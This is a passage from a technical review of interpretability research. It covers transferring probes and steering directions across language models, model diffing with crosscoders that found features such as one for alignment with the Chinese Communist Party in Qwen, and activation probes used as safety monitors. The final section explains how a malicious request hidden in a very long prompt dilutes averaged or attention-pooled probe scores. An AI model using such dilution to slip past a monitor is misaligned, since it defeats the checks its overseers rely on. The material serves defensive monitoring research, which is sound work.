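The list has k entries regardless of the model's width. If the anchors are dog and truck and the measure is the angle, cat becomes (90°, 135°) in both A and B. In C, it becomes (90°, 162°) because stretching changes angles. The method therefore removes differences caused by rotation but not those caused by stretching.

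In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) use these lists to move probes between models. They join a model's activations from all its layers into one long vector, so they don't have to choose a layer, and measure the angles between these vectors. They train a probe on the angles in one model and apply it unchanged to another. The new model only has to process the 300 or 600 anchors, and its outputs don't need labels.

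In a further check, ordinary probes performed at chance when moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. The anchored probes transferred well.

### One labeled atlas for many models

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, use one labeled dictionary as a fixed reference, which they call a Concept Atlas. Theirs is a published SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. To look for chess in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher would follow these steps:

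1. Run the same 500,000 sentences through Gemma and Llama. For each sentence, record the highest value that every Llama neuron and every atlas feature reaches.
2. Fit a matrix T in which each row describes one Llama neuron as a mixture of atlas features.
3. Write a query, which is a list with a 1 for each atlas feature whose label concerns chess and a 0 for every other feature.
4. Compute the cosine between the query and each row of T. The neurons with the highest scores are the candidates.
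5. To steer Llama towards chess, add the list of scores to its activations and rescale the result to the original length.

In the paper's example, one of the top neurons responds to commentary on chess games. The sentences total about 15 million tokens, 1/200 of what Goodfire used for a single SAE.

Puri and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral-8B and three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared five ways of fitting T: Procrustes, linear regression, covariance, correlation, and a simplified version of Semantic Lens, which describes each neuron by the texts that activate it most.

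One test used 454 Llama neurons with reliable descriptions and 20 generated sentences about each neuron's concept. Each set of sentences was turned into an atlas query, and the test measured how highly each method ranked the right neuron. The score is the average of 1/rank, so it is 1 if the right neuron always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Procrustes scored 0.97, Semantic Lens 0.80, correlation 0.25, covariance 0.16 and linear regression 0.03, compared with 0.015 for chance.

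The 0.97 applies to an easy case. The chance level matches a random ranking of 454 neurons, so the right neuron was apparently ranked only against others with clean descriptions, not the rest of the roughly 14,000 in the layer. Another test used 100 randomly chosen atlas features and measured how closely the translated direction's ranking of sentences matched the feature's own. Procrustes scored between 0.36 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0.046 is chance. That was still about twice as good as the best alternative.

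In the steering test, a language model judged whether the continuations of 32 prompts expressed each of ten concepts. A score of 0 means no improvement over the unsteered model, and 100 means every continuation expressed the concept. Procrustes scored 85 when the researchers steered five Llama layers at once, compared with 48 for correlation and 2 for random directions. It scored between 27 and 55 on single Llama layers, and correlation and covariance both scored higher at layer 12. It scored about 24 on GPT-2 and Qwen 3B.

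These figures probably overstate how well the method works. They use the best of ten steering strengths, and the judge counted any clear mention of the topic, even in bad text. In one of the paper's examples, Llama's joke about Reddit comments repeats that it doesn't understand the joke.

### One dictionary for several models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train a shared dictionary from the start. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same numbered list of features. At each training step, the software picks one model at random and encodes its activations for a batch of images as a few active features. The decoders then try to rebuild every model's activations from that one code. With Z for the code, and A_j and D_j for model j's activations and decoder, the loss is

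|A₁ − ZD₁| + |A₂ − ZD₂| + |A₃ − ZD₃|

The software then updates the encoder and decoder of the model it picked. After training, a feature should have the same meaning whichever model's activations it came from, so it needs only one label for every model.

The experiments used the final layers of three image models. DinoV2 learned from images alone, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and a ViT learned to classify photographs. The shared dictionary included features for colours, basic shapes, parts of objects and whole objects. Features shared by more of the models tended to be more important for reconstructing the activations. DinoV2 had some features that the other two lacked.

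The shared dictionary contained common features that SAEs trained on each model separately had missed. This is weak evidence that joint training is more sensitive, since two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also differ a lot.

The loss favours features that the models share. If a feature reduces the error by 1 in every model that has it, a feature in all three models lowers the loss by 3, while one found only in DinoV2 lowers it by 1. Each code can use only a few features, so it usually includes the shared feature rather than the DinoV2 one. Adding a fourth model also requires training a new encoder and decoder, whereas an atlas needs only a new matrix.

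### Pairing activations when the tokens differ

All these methods need matched activations, which are harder to get from language models with different tokenizers. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by comparing only models with the same tokenizer. They paired each SAE feature in one model with the feature in the other whose token-by-token activations correlated most closely with its own, and found that the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. But they had first removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or had no keyword in common, so the result is little evidence about features without a close match.

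When two models use different tokenizers, the simplest way to pair their activations is to use only the last token of each text, as Sadeghi and Becker do. In a standard language model, only that position has access to the whole text. This gives one pair per text and leaves the other activations unused.

Puri and colleagues instead take the highest value of each coordinate over the whole sentence, which is called max-pooling. If a feature has strengths 0, 5 and 1 on the three tokens of a phrase in one model, and 0, 0, 4 and 1 on the four tokens in another, the paired values are 5 and 4. The highest values of different coordinates may come from different tokens, so max-pooling can create a vector the model never produced. For example, two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 2) give (3, 2). In the ranking test, max-pooling still worked better than averaging with Procrustes, scoring 0.49 against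 0.44 on one Llama layer, but averaging was slightly better with covariance and correlation.

A mapping fitted on pairs of whole sentences can also locate individual words in another model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes separate models for English, French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. A rotation fitted on activations from the ends of sentences carried a concept, such as a particular country, from the English model into another. That model then gave the matching answer, such as the country's capital, in 66 to 85% of cases. Inserting an activation from the same model, which needs no rotation, worked in 76 to 98% of cases.

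Another option is to pair words instead of texts. The Jacobian lens gives every model a direction for each word in its vocabulary, so the directions for "spider" in two models can be paired regardless of what text the models have processed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports results for 56 pairings of language models from different families. About halfway through the network, directions mapped from one model to the other by a rotation identified the right word among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for ridge regression and 98.2% for the receiving model's own directions. The method only covers concepts that have their own word.

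### Which layer goes with which?

Most researchers match layers by relative depth, so layer 20 of a 32-layer model goes with layer 30 of a 48-layer model. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the small model and chose the layer in the large model with the highest SVCCA score. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses the middle of both networks, where the signal shared between models was most consistent.

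In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used software that learns how the layers of two models match. For each layer of the target model, a small network assigns a weight to every layer of the source model, and the weights can change with the input. The weighted mixture then goes through a map that is the same for all layers. They trained the method on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

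The mapping to each target layer used a band of neighbouring source layers at roughly the same relative depth. Using only one source layer made the results much worse. In mappings from smaller to larger models, the mapped activation was closer to the correct activation than to any other 81% of the time, compared with 69% when the researchers matched layers by relative depth.

The gain was much smaller when they applied a probe for hallucinations to the mapped activations. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. The learned match raised AUROC from 66.4% to 69.3% for smaller-to-larger pairs, but only from 65.4% to 65.8% for larger-to-smaller pairs. Relative depth is therefore a reasonable default for moving a probe.

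### Do probes still work in another family of models?

Bakker and Louizos ran the broadest test of this. They used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for most tasks, and four models from different families for mathematics. The probes predicted which answer to a question was correct, whether a safety classifier would call the model's output unsafe, or whether an unfinished solution would turn out right. When there were several source models, the researchers chose the probe that transferred best among them, without using labels from the target model. The table gives AUROC in percent.

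| Task | Probe trained on the same model | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (two choices) | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe output, BeaverTails | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe output, Toxic-chat | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

The large drop on TruthfulQA came mostly from one weak model, Llama-3.2-3B, on which every imported probe performed close to chance. A difference in size alone was less of a problem. A probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 94.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 96.0% for a native probe, but transfer from the larger model to the smaller one failed.

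Some failures would be hard to predict. Imported probes for correct trivia answers worked well on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but imported probes for correct mathematics scored 52.4%. A mathematics probe trained on that model reached about 78.5%, so the information was there but the imported probes didn't detect it. A developer therefore can't assume that one successful transfer means the next probe will work, and needs at least a few labeled examples from the new model to check.

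Sadeghi and Becker compared probes with steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts and used them to move directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between every pair of models. Imported probes kept 81 to 91% of the native probe's AUROC above chance. Imported steering directions had 44 to 93% of the native effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had set in advance, so the difference is only a tendency. Even so, a successful probe transfer does not show that the matching steering direction will work.

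Chen and colleagues found similar unevenness with directions that change the language of a model's answer. When transferred between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between.

Safety directions can also transfer to quite different kinds of model. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports that directions from Llama-3.1-8B reduced unsafe output from an image generator and a video generator. Stronger steering reduced it further but made the output somewhat less useful.

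### Can a good map miss a rare concept?

The main objection is that fitting a map favors accuracy on typical activations, and the concepts that matter most for safety may be rare. Suppose a concept moves an activation as far from the average as a typical text does, but appears in only 10 of 100,000 texts. A map that ignores the concept completely would explain 69.99% of the variance, while one that handled it perfectly would explain 70%, a difference too small to notice.

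If a concept never appears in the fitting texts, ridge regression can map its direction to zero. Suppose the fitting inputs are represented as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in model A and as (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model B. The fitted map sends A's first coordinate to B's second, and sends A's second coordinate to zero. A rotation can't send a direction to zero because it preserves lengths, but if thousands of directions are missing from the fitting texts, it may send any of them to the wrong place. *PRISM* (2026), which concerns AI models that use software tools, fits its map only on harmless inputs and keeps only the directions with the most variance, so it could discard a direction that matters only for harmful requests before the regression starts.

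*Atlas-Alignment* shows that linear regression can fit closely without locating a concept correctly. The table gives the neuron-ranking score (1 is perfect) for different numbers of sentences used for fitting.

| Sentences | Linear regression | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Adding data ruined the regression, when it should have improved it. One possible reason is that regression without a penalty can give huge weights to atlas features that are active in only a few sentences. If a chess neuron has a weight of 1 on "chess" and a spurious weight of 50 on some rare feature, its cosine with the chess query is only 0.02. The problem would then be with unpenalized regression, not with linear maps in general. The good results for ridge regression elsewhere support this explanation.

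Sadeghi and Becker's results count partly against the objection. Their maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so the fit did get worse on the relevant texts. Yet the imported probes kept most of their accuracy. A probe depends on only one direction, and a map can get that direction right while getting many others wrong. The rotations between Jacobian-lens directions also worked on words when neither the words nor related forms of them were in the fitting set.

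But truthfulness, sentiment and ordinary vocabulary are common properties, and Wikipedia contains plenty of text that varies in each. Evidence on rarer properties is limited. When Bakker and Louizos tried their BeaverTails probes on three newer models, AUROC fell to between 57.5 and 79.2%. Only 1 to 5% of those models' outputs were unsafe, or roughly 2 to 10 examples in a test set of 200, so the figures are too noisy to show whether the probes failed. Losses in performance were also larger when the researchers allowed only 10% false alarms, which is closer to how a monitor would operate.

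An atlas is also limited to the concepts that its own model has. A Gemma atlas might have no feature for the political narratives that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen, and a researcher could not then use it to search for them. The reverse case, where the new model lacks the concept, is easier to miss because the method still returns a ranked list of neurons. The researcher therefore has to read the texts that activate the top neuron before believing its label.

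## How can a tool find what one model represents and another does not?

Model diffing software compares the internals of two models and lists the features or directions that only one of them seems to have. Researchers then try to work out what these mean. They can use this method without knowing which concept to look for, whereas an atlas or an imported probe only helps them look for a concept that somebody has already found in one of the models.

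The easiest comparison is between a model and its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning starts from the original parameters and usually changes them only slightly, so the two versions have nearly the same coordinates, and a researcher can subtract one activation from the other.

### Subtracting one version from the other

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions of a model. They recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens, and for each position j they averaged the difference over all the texts:

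δ_j = average of (h_tuned,j − h_original,j)

The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. To interpret δ, the researchers used the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated words (a word, an arrow, the same word again), so that the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the vector represents. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model with δ while it answered 20 unrelated prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

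One version of Qwen2.5-7B had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Patchscope turned its δ into a list that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering produced a joke about "cozy cat coffee". Another version had been trained on risky financial advice. Its list included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and steering produced a pitch for high-growth stocks in response to the same request.

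The researchers studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the cat-loving model, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, 6 gave harmful advice in one field, and 6 played a game that required hiding a secret word. AI agents based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. Some agents received the readings of δ, and others received ordinary answers to the 20 prompts instead. Most could also send further prompts to both versions and compare the answers. A grader given the correct answer scored each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had the general idea.

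| What the agent received | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of δ | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Readings of δ | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Agents that saw only outputs did well on the guessing game, because those models openly revealed it.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

The likely reason is that all the fine-tuning texts had something in common. If every text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an article about football. To test this, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ with the original's. For example, if δ points along the first coordinate and the activations are (1.4, 0.9) in the fine-tuned version and (0.2, 0.7) in the original, the edited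 activation is (0.2, 0.9). The edit made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts but made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but edits along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

More varied training weakens the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models still learned the false facts, although one Llama model learned them noticeably less well. Fine-tuning a model for general chat, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. The 91% therefore applies to models that researchers made for experiments, and a developer comparing two releases of a chatbot would probably learn much less from δ.

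Averaging can also hide rare differences. A new feature that reaches strength 10 on one text in 10,000 adds only 0.001 to the average. Finding it requires a method that breaks the difference into separate features. If the two models come from different developers, they don't share coordinates, so subtracting one's representations from the other's is meaningless and the method has to compare them another way.

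### One list of features, two sets of directions

A crosscoder does both. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on matched activations from two models, an idea that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the version used by Jiralerspong and Bricken, each model has its own encoder E and decoder D. Leaving out constants, the feature strengths f and the two reconstructions are

f = BatchTopK(½(E_A h_A + E_B h_B))

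ĥ_A = D_A f and ĥ_B = D_B f

Training minimises the joint reconstruction error,

|h_A − ĥ_A|² + |h_B − ĥ_B|²

Each feature has one strength on a given input and two directions, one in each model's activation space. A "cat" feature can have different directions in Llama and Qwen, and the two models can have different widths.

The lengths of these directions indicate which model uses the feature. If |a| is the length in model A and |b| the length in model B, the relative decoder norm is

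R = |a| / (|a| + |b|)

If model B does not use a feature, |b| should be close to zero and R close to 1. An R near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and an R near 0 means that only B does.

In practice, the number of features is limited, so the joint loss favours those that help both models, as in the universal sparse autoencoder of Thasarathan and colleagues. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.89. Their Qwen directions were still about an eighth as long as their Llama directions, so someone has to choose how short a direction must be for the feature to count as absent from a model.

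### How a sparsity penalty creates false exclusives

The original crosscoder seemed to avoid this problem, because its features fell neatly into shared ones and ones exclusive to each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this neat division was largely an artifact of training. Instead of BatchTopK, the original crosscoder limits the use of features with a penalty:

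λ × the sum over all features of f × (|a| + |b|)

Suppose a concept contributes 1 to a chat model's activation and 0.2 to the base model's, and λ is 0.5. For each model, training looks for the reconstructed contribution u that minimises

(true contribution − u)² + 0.5u

The answer is the true contribution minus 0.25, or zero if that is negative. This gives 0.75 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so chat training appears to have added the concept even though the base model already had it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

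They call the other problem latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature instead of one shared feature. Suppose the concept contributes a vector of length 1 to each model's activations. One shared feature at strength 1, with two directions of length 1, has a penalty of 2λ. The two separate features have a penalty of λ each, or 2λ in total. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the correct one. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features in the same crosscoder that pointed in exactly the same direction. BatchTopK discourages such pairs because it limits how many features can be active, and a pair uses two of them.

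False exclusives can be detected by checking whether a supposedly chat-only feature helps to explain the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues take the feature's direction in the chat model, d, and find the multiple β that fits best:

β_base = the β that minimises the sum over inputs of |β f d − h_base|²

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat, and β_base is then divided by β_chat. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.2, which correctly shows that the base model has some of the concept.

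Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Using the crosscoder with the penalty, they classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed a more detailed version of this test. Using BatchTopK, they classified fewer features as chat-only, and most passed.

To test whether the features affected the model's behavior, the researchers also added chat-specific features to the base model's activation, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features most specific to the chat model in half by relative decoder norm. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half reduced the gap by 50%, and the other half by only 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, this ranking did not identify the more important features.

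The BatchTopK features included one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for refusals with different triggers. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. But over a whole answer, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct affected the predictions at least as much as the reconstructed part, so reading every feature on the list would still miss much of what chat training changed.

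### Reserving features for each model

BatchTopK removes most of the false exclusives, but it keeps the preference for shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) deals with this by dividing up the dictionary before training. In their main experiments, it had 131,072 features, of which 5% were reserved for model A, 5% for model B, and 90% were shared. The loss is

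|h_A − D_A(f_A, f_S)|² + |h_B − D_B(f_B, f_S)|² + 0.03 L_aux

where f_A, f_B and f_S are the strengths of the features in each group. The last term revives features that have stopped being active, by training them to reconstruct whatever the active features missed. Features reserved for A never contribute to B's reconstruction, so B's errors cannot push them towards becoming shared.

The relative decoder norm therefore no longer shows whether a feature is exclusive to one model, because it is exactly 1 for every feature reserved for A, whatever that feature represents. A DFC trained on two identical copies of a model would still have about 13,000 "exclusive" features, so researchers have to test after training whether a feature is actually exclusive.

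The first tests used artificial data with known answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Of these, 51 were exclusive to model A and 51 to model B. Each activation was the sum of the concepts present in one example, each at a random strength, plus a little noise. To imitate a different architecture, they passed model B's concepts through a random linear map and a shift. They counted a concept as found if the cosine similarity between its direction and a feature's direction was above 0.8.

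After training on 800 million pairs, the DFC had found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a variant that sets some features aside for information common to both models. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. Every design learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the DFC.

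However, the rate of false positives was generally higher. Some reserved features represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The artificial data is also a favorable test case, because every concept in it is a direction and the two models differ by a simple map.

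### Moving a personality from Llama to Qwen

To compare Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million matched pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. Because the models' tokenizers differ, they paired the last tokens of matching stretches of text, which worked for 99.2% of a sample of 1,000 texts. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 GPUs, and training took another day on one GPU. Labeling the features required about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1.

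Before looking for differences, they checked that the shared features meant the same thing in both models. They started with directions for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" behavior, which they had derived from Llama's activations without using the crosscoder. For each one, they found the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosines with it, w₁ to w₁₀. They then averaged the same features' Qwen directions, d₁ to d₁₀, using those cosines as weights:

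v = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₀d₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

Finally, they rescaled v to the length of the original direction and steered Qwen with it. The sycophantic direction made both models flatter, and the hallucinating direction made them invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil direction made Llama's answers bleak and nihilistic, and Qwen's manipulative.

No single feature was close to any of these directions (the highest cosine was 0.38), so the match depended on combining several features. The ten features for "evil" included ones for sadistic violence, manipulation, and attempts to bypass an AI model's safety rules. The evidence that the transfers worked is a set of example answers, which shows that the shared features line up to some extent but not how precisely.

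### What does an exclusivity score measure?

To test the reserved features, Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to transfer them to the other model by a separate route. They trained a stitching map between Llama and Qwen, used it to convert a feature's direction, and steered each model with its own version. The prompts were open-ended, such as "What's on your mind?", and the steering strength went from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and

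exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

A Llama feature labeled "legal language" scored 1 because both models kept repeating the word "problem". One for mathematical vectors scored 2 because both shifted to mathematics but used different terms. A feature for floating islands scored 5 because Llama wrote about an island resort, while Qwen repeated phrases about "the user".

The DFC's reserved features received a score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided features, many of which scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same with both methods. The researchers also checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand to make sure they agreed with human judgment.

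A judge like this can establish whether two sets of answers move towards the same topic, but not why a transfer failed. Qwen can presumably represent a floating island, so the 5 may only mean that the stitching map sent a rare direction to the wrong place. The published formula also adds the map's constant offset to the converted direction, which is appropriate for an activation but not for a step between two activations. A large offset would push Qwen the same way whatever the feature. Consistent with this, strongly steered Qwen repeats phrases about "the user" in three of the five published examples, though this could also be how the model breaks down.

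Claude also wrote the labels, selected the features worth investigating, and rated whether steering had a clear effect. If Claude misunderstands a topic, the same mistake can affect every stage. The researchers removed features whose steering Claude could not interpret, so features with subtle effects may never receive an exclusivity score.

### Political slant and copyright

The best-known result is the Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Unsteered Qwen refused to answer when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When the researchers subtracted the feature, Qwen's answer described the protests and reports of civilian deaths. When they added it, Qwen's answer defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. They also found narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong, and Chinese lending to developing countries.

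Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Adding it turned balanced answers about the United States into claims of American superiority. When steered strongly, Llama responded to a request to describe Italy by praising America's military and economy. Qwen likewise brought up the Communist Party when steered on questions about other countries, so neither feature seems to represent propaganda or national pride in general.

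Claude rated the answers to 30 questions at each steering strength, and each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. But a feature reserved for Qwen has no direction of its own in Llama, so steering Llama with it requires some conversion between the models. A failed conversion could also explain why the feature had almost no effect there.

An "exclusive" feature is a representation that the other model lacks, though that model may still have the concept. Llama's training data certainly included text about the Chinese Communist Party. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Party that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. The feature's name depends on the steering results, whereas Claude's earlier label, based on the texts that activated the feature most, described it as being about human rights issues, dissent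 and persecution in China.

The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 2,880 and 4,096 numbers, respectively. One GPT-OSS feature controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Adding the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it made the model stop refusing requests for song lyrics and book passages, but the model mostly made up the text instead of reciting it. Another feature made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT.

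The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Communist Party. This is only partly independent confirmation, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

### From 6,553 candidates to a handful

These findings are a tiny fraction of the features the DFC marked as exclusive. The table shows how many features remained at each stage of the Llama–Qwen comparison.

| Stage | Reserved for Llama | Reserved for Qwen |
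|---|---|---|
| All features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,178 | 5,929 |
| Active, with a label that predicts where | 4,133 | 5,129 |
| Selected by Claude as important | 351 | 251 |
| Presented as clear differences after steering | 1 | 4 |

Most of the features Claude selected concerned general safety topics. Both models had reserved features for hacking, sexual content, violence, and attempts to bypass safety rules, although the models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behavior through different internal mechanisms, but they describe many of these features as likely false positives.

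A perfect exclusivity score of 5 does not guarantee that only one model represents a feature. A random sample of features with this score included hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and leap years and Ubuntu software installation in Qwen. Llama probably represents leap years too.

The results also vary between training runs. With 5% of the features reserved for each model, three runs with different random starting values all found the broad Communist Party feature. Only two found features for American exceptionalism, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Chinese lending, and only one found a feature for the origins of COVID-19. The standard crosscoder had a broad feature for authoritarian governments, but it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a researcher working down the ranking would probably have stopped before reaching it.

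Repeating the training makes it less likely that a feature will be missed. If each run has an independent two-in-three chance of finding a feature, three runs will all miss it about 4% of the time, rising to about 30% if the chance is one in three. But every additional run produces thousands more candidates to check, and most of them will not correspond to a difference in behavior.

### Would comparing outputs find as much?

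Comparing the models' answers directly is simpler and doesn't require access to activations. Any difference it finds is a difference in behavior, but it misses differences that nobody asks the right question to reveal. Minder, Slocum and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that activations can help find these differences. In their experiment, agents given activation differences and no further prompts did far better than agents that could send 50 prompts. However, the fine-tuned models they tested had unusually strong traces of fine-tuning in their activations.

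The case for the DFC is less clear, because Jiralerspong and Bricken compared it only with other crosscoders. They expected to find the political features, since Rager and colleagues had already used automated questioning to look for forbidden topics in language models. The copyright feature did surprise them and is their best example of an unknown difference. But anyone who asked both models for the lyrics of a famous song could have noticed that only GPT-OSS refused on copyright grounds.

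Some methods make output comparisons more sensitive to rare behavior. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) exaggerate the difference between two models' scores for the next token. For example, if fine-tuning raises a harmful word's score by 1, tripling that change makes the word about 7 times as likely relative to words with unchanged scores. This could reveal a behavior that would otherwise take thousands of samples to appear, but only if the prompt produces some difference to exaggerate.

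Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the crosscoder to generate candidates, then checking them with steering and behavioral tests. This makes sense for comparing models from different developers, where nobody has a list of what to look for. But their motivating example for model diffing, the GPT-4o update that flattered users, was a change between two versions of one model. In their preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, their method had trouble isolating the differences. The BatchTopK crosscoder is better supported for such comparisons, but its test on Gemma used a base model and a chat model, which probably differ much more than two consecutive releases of a chatbot.

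## How can representations be monitored during training and in use?

Model diffing gives researchers a list of candidate differences to check one by one, while a monitor looks for one known property in every conversation or at every stage of training. Each reading therefore has to use very little compute, so most software that monitors activations uses probes. The model already computes its activations when it answers, and a probe adds only a small calculation.

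### From activations to an alarm

The simplest probe is linear. For the activation x_j at token j, it computes the score

s_j = w · x_j

where w is a list of learned weights, one for each coordinate of the activation. A conversation of n tokens gives n scores, which the software has to combine into one, a step called pooling. With simple averaging and a learned constant b, the result is

z = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n + b

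p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula turns z into a number between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm if p is above a chosen threshold.

To find w and b, a researcher runs conversations labeled harmful or harmless through the model. Training then minimises the sum of −log p over the harmful conversations and −log(1 − p) over the harmless ones. A harmless conversation adds 0.69 to the total if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.99, so confident mistakes count most. PyPI's *lmprobe* page describes an open-source library for building such classifiers.

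A probe learns to use any difference between its harmful and harmless training examples. If every harmful example mentions hacking and every harmless one is a recipe, the probe will detect computer security in general. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data included harmless security questions, such as how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. It also included ordinary chats, coding requests, and security conversations that began innocently and in some cases turned malicious several messages later.

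The threshold is a separate choice. Lowering it catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose it by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on data they had not used for training. Because almost all traffic is harmless, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. False alarms on harmless security questions had less weight than missed attacks.

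### Why long prompts defeat an average

Suppose a malicious request is 50 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 4, while harmless tokens score −1. If the request comes with 50 harmless tokens, the average is 1.5. If it sits inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −0.9997, which is too close to the −1 of a prompt with no attack for any practical threshold to separate them.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The design in EleutherAI's *attention probes* learns from the activations which tokens deserve the most weight. With q as a second list of learned weights, token j gets the weight

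a_j = exp(q · x_j) / [exp(q · x₁) + … + exp(q · x_n)]

This helps, but the weights still have to add up to 1. If q · x is higher by 5 on the malicious tokens, each gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless token. Together they have 99% of the total weight in the 100-token prompt but only 0.8% in the 900,000-token prompt, where the pooled score is again close to −1.

Taking the highest score in the conversation avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as the conversation gets longer. Assuming tokens are independent and one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

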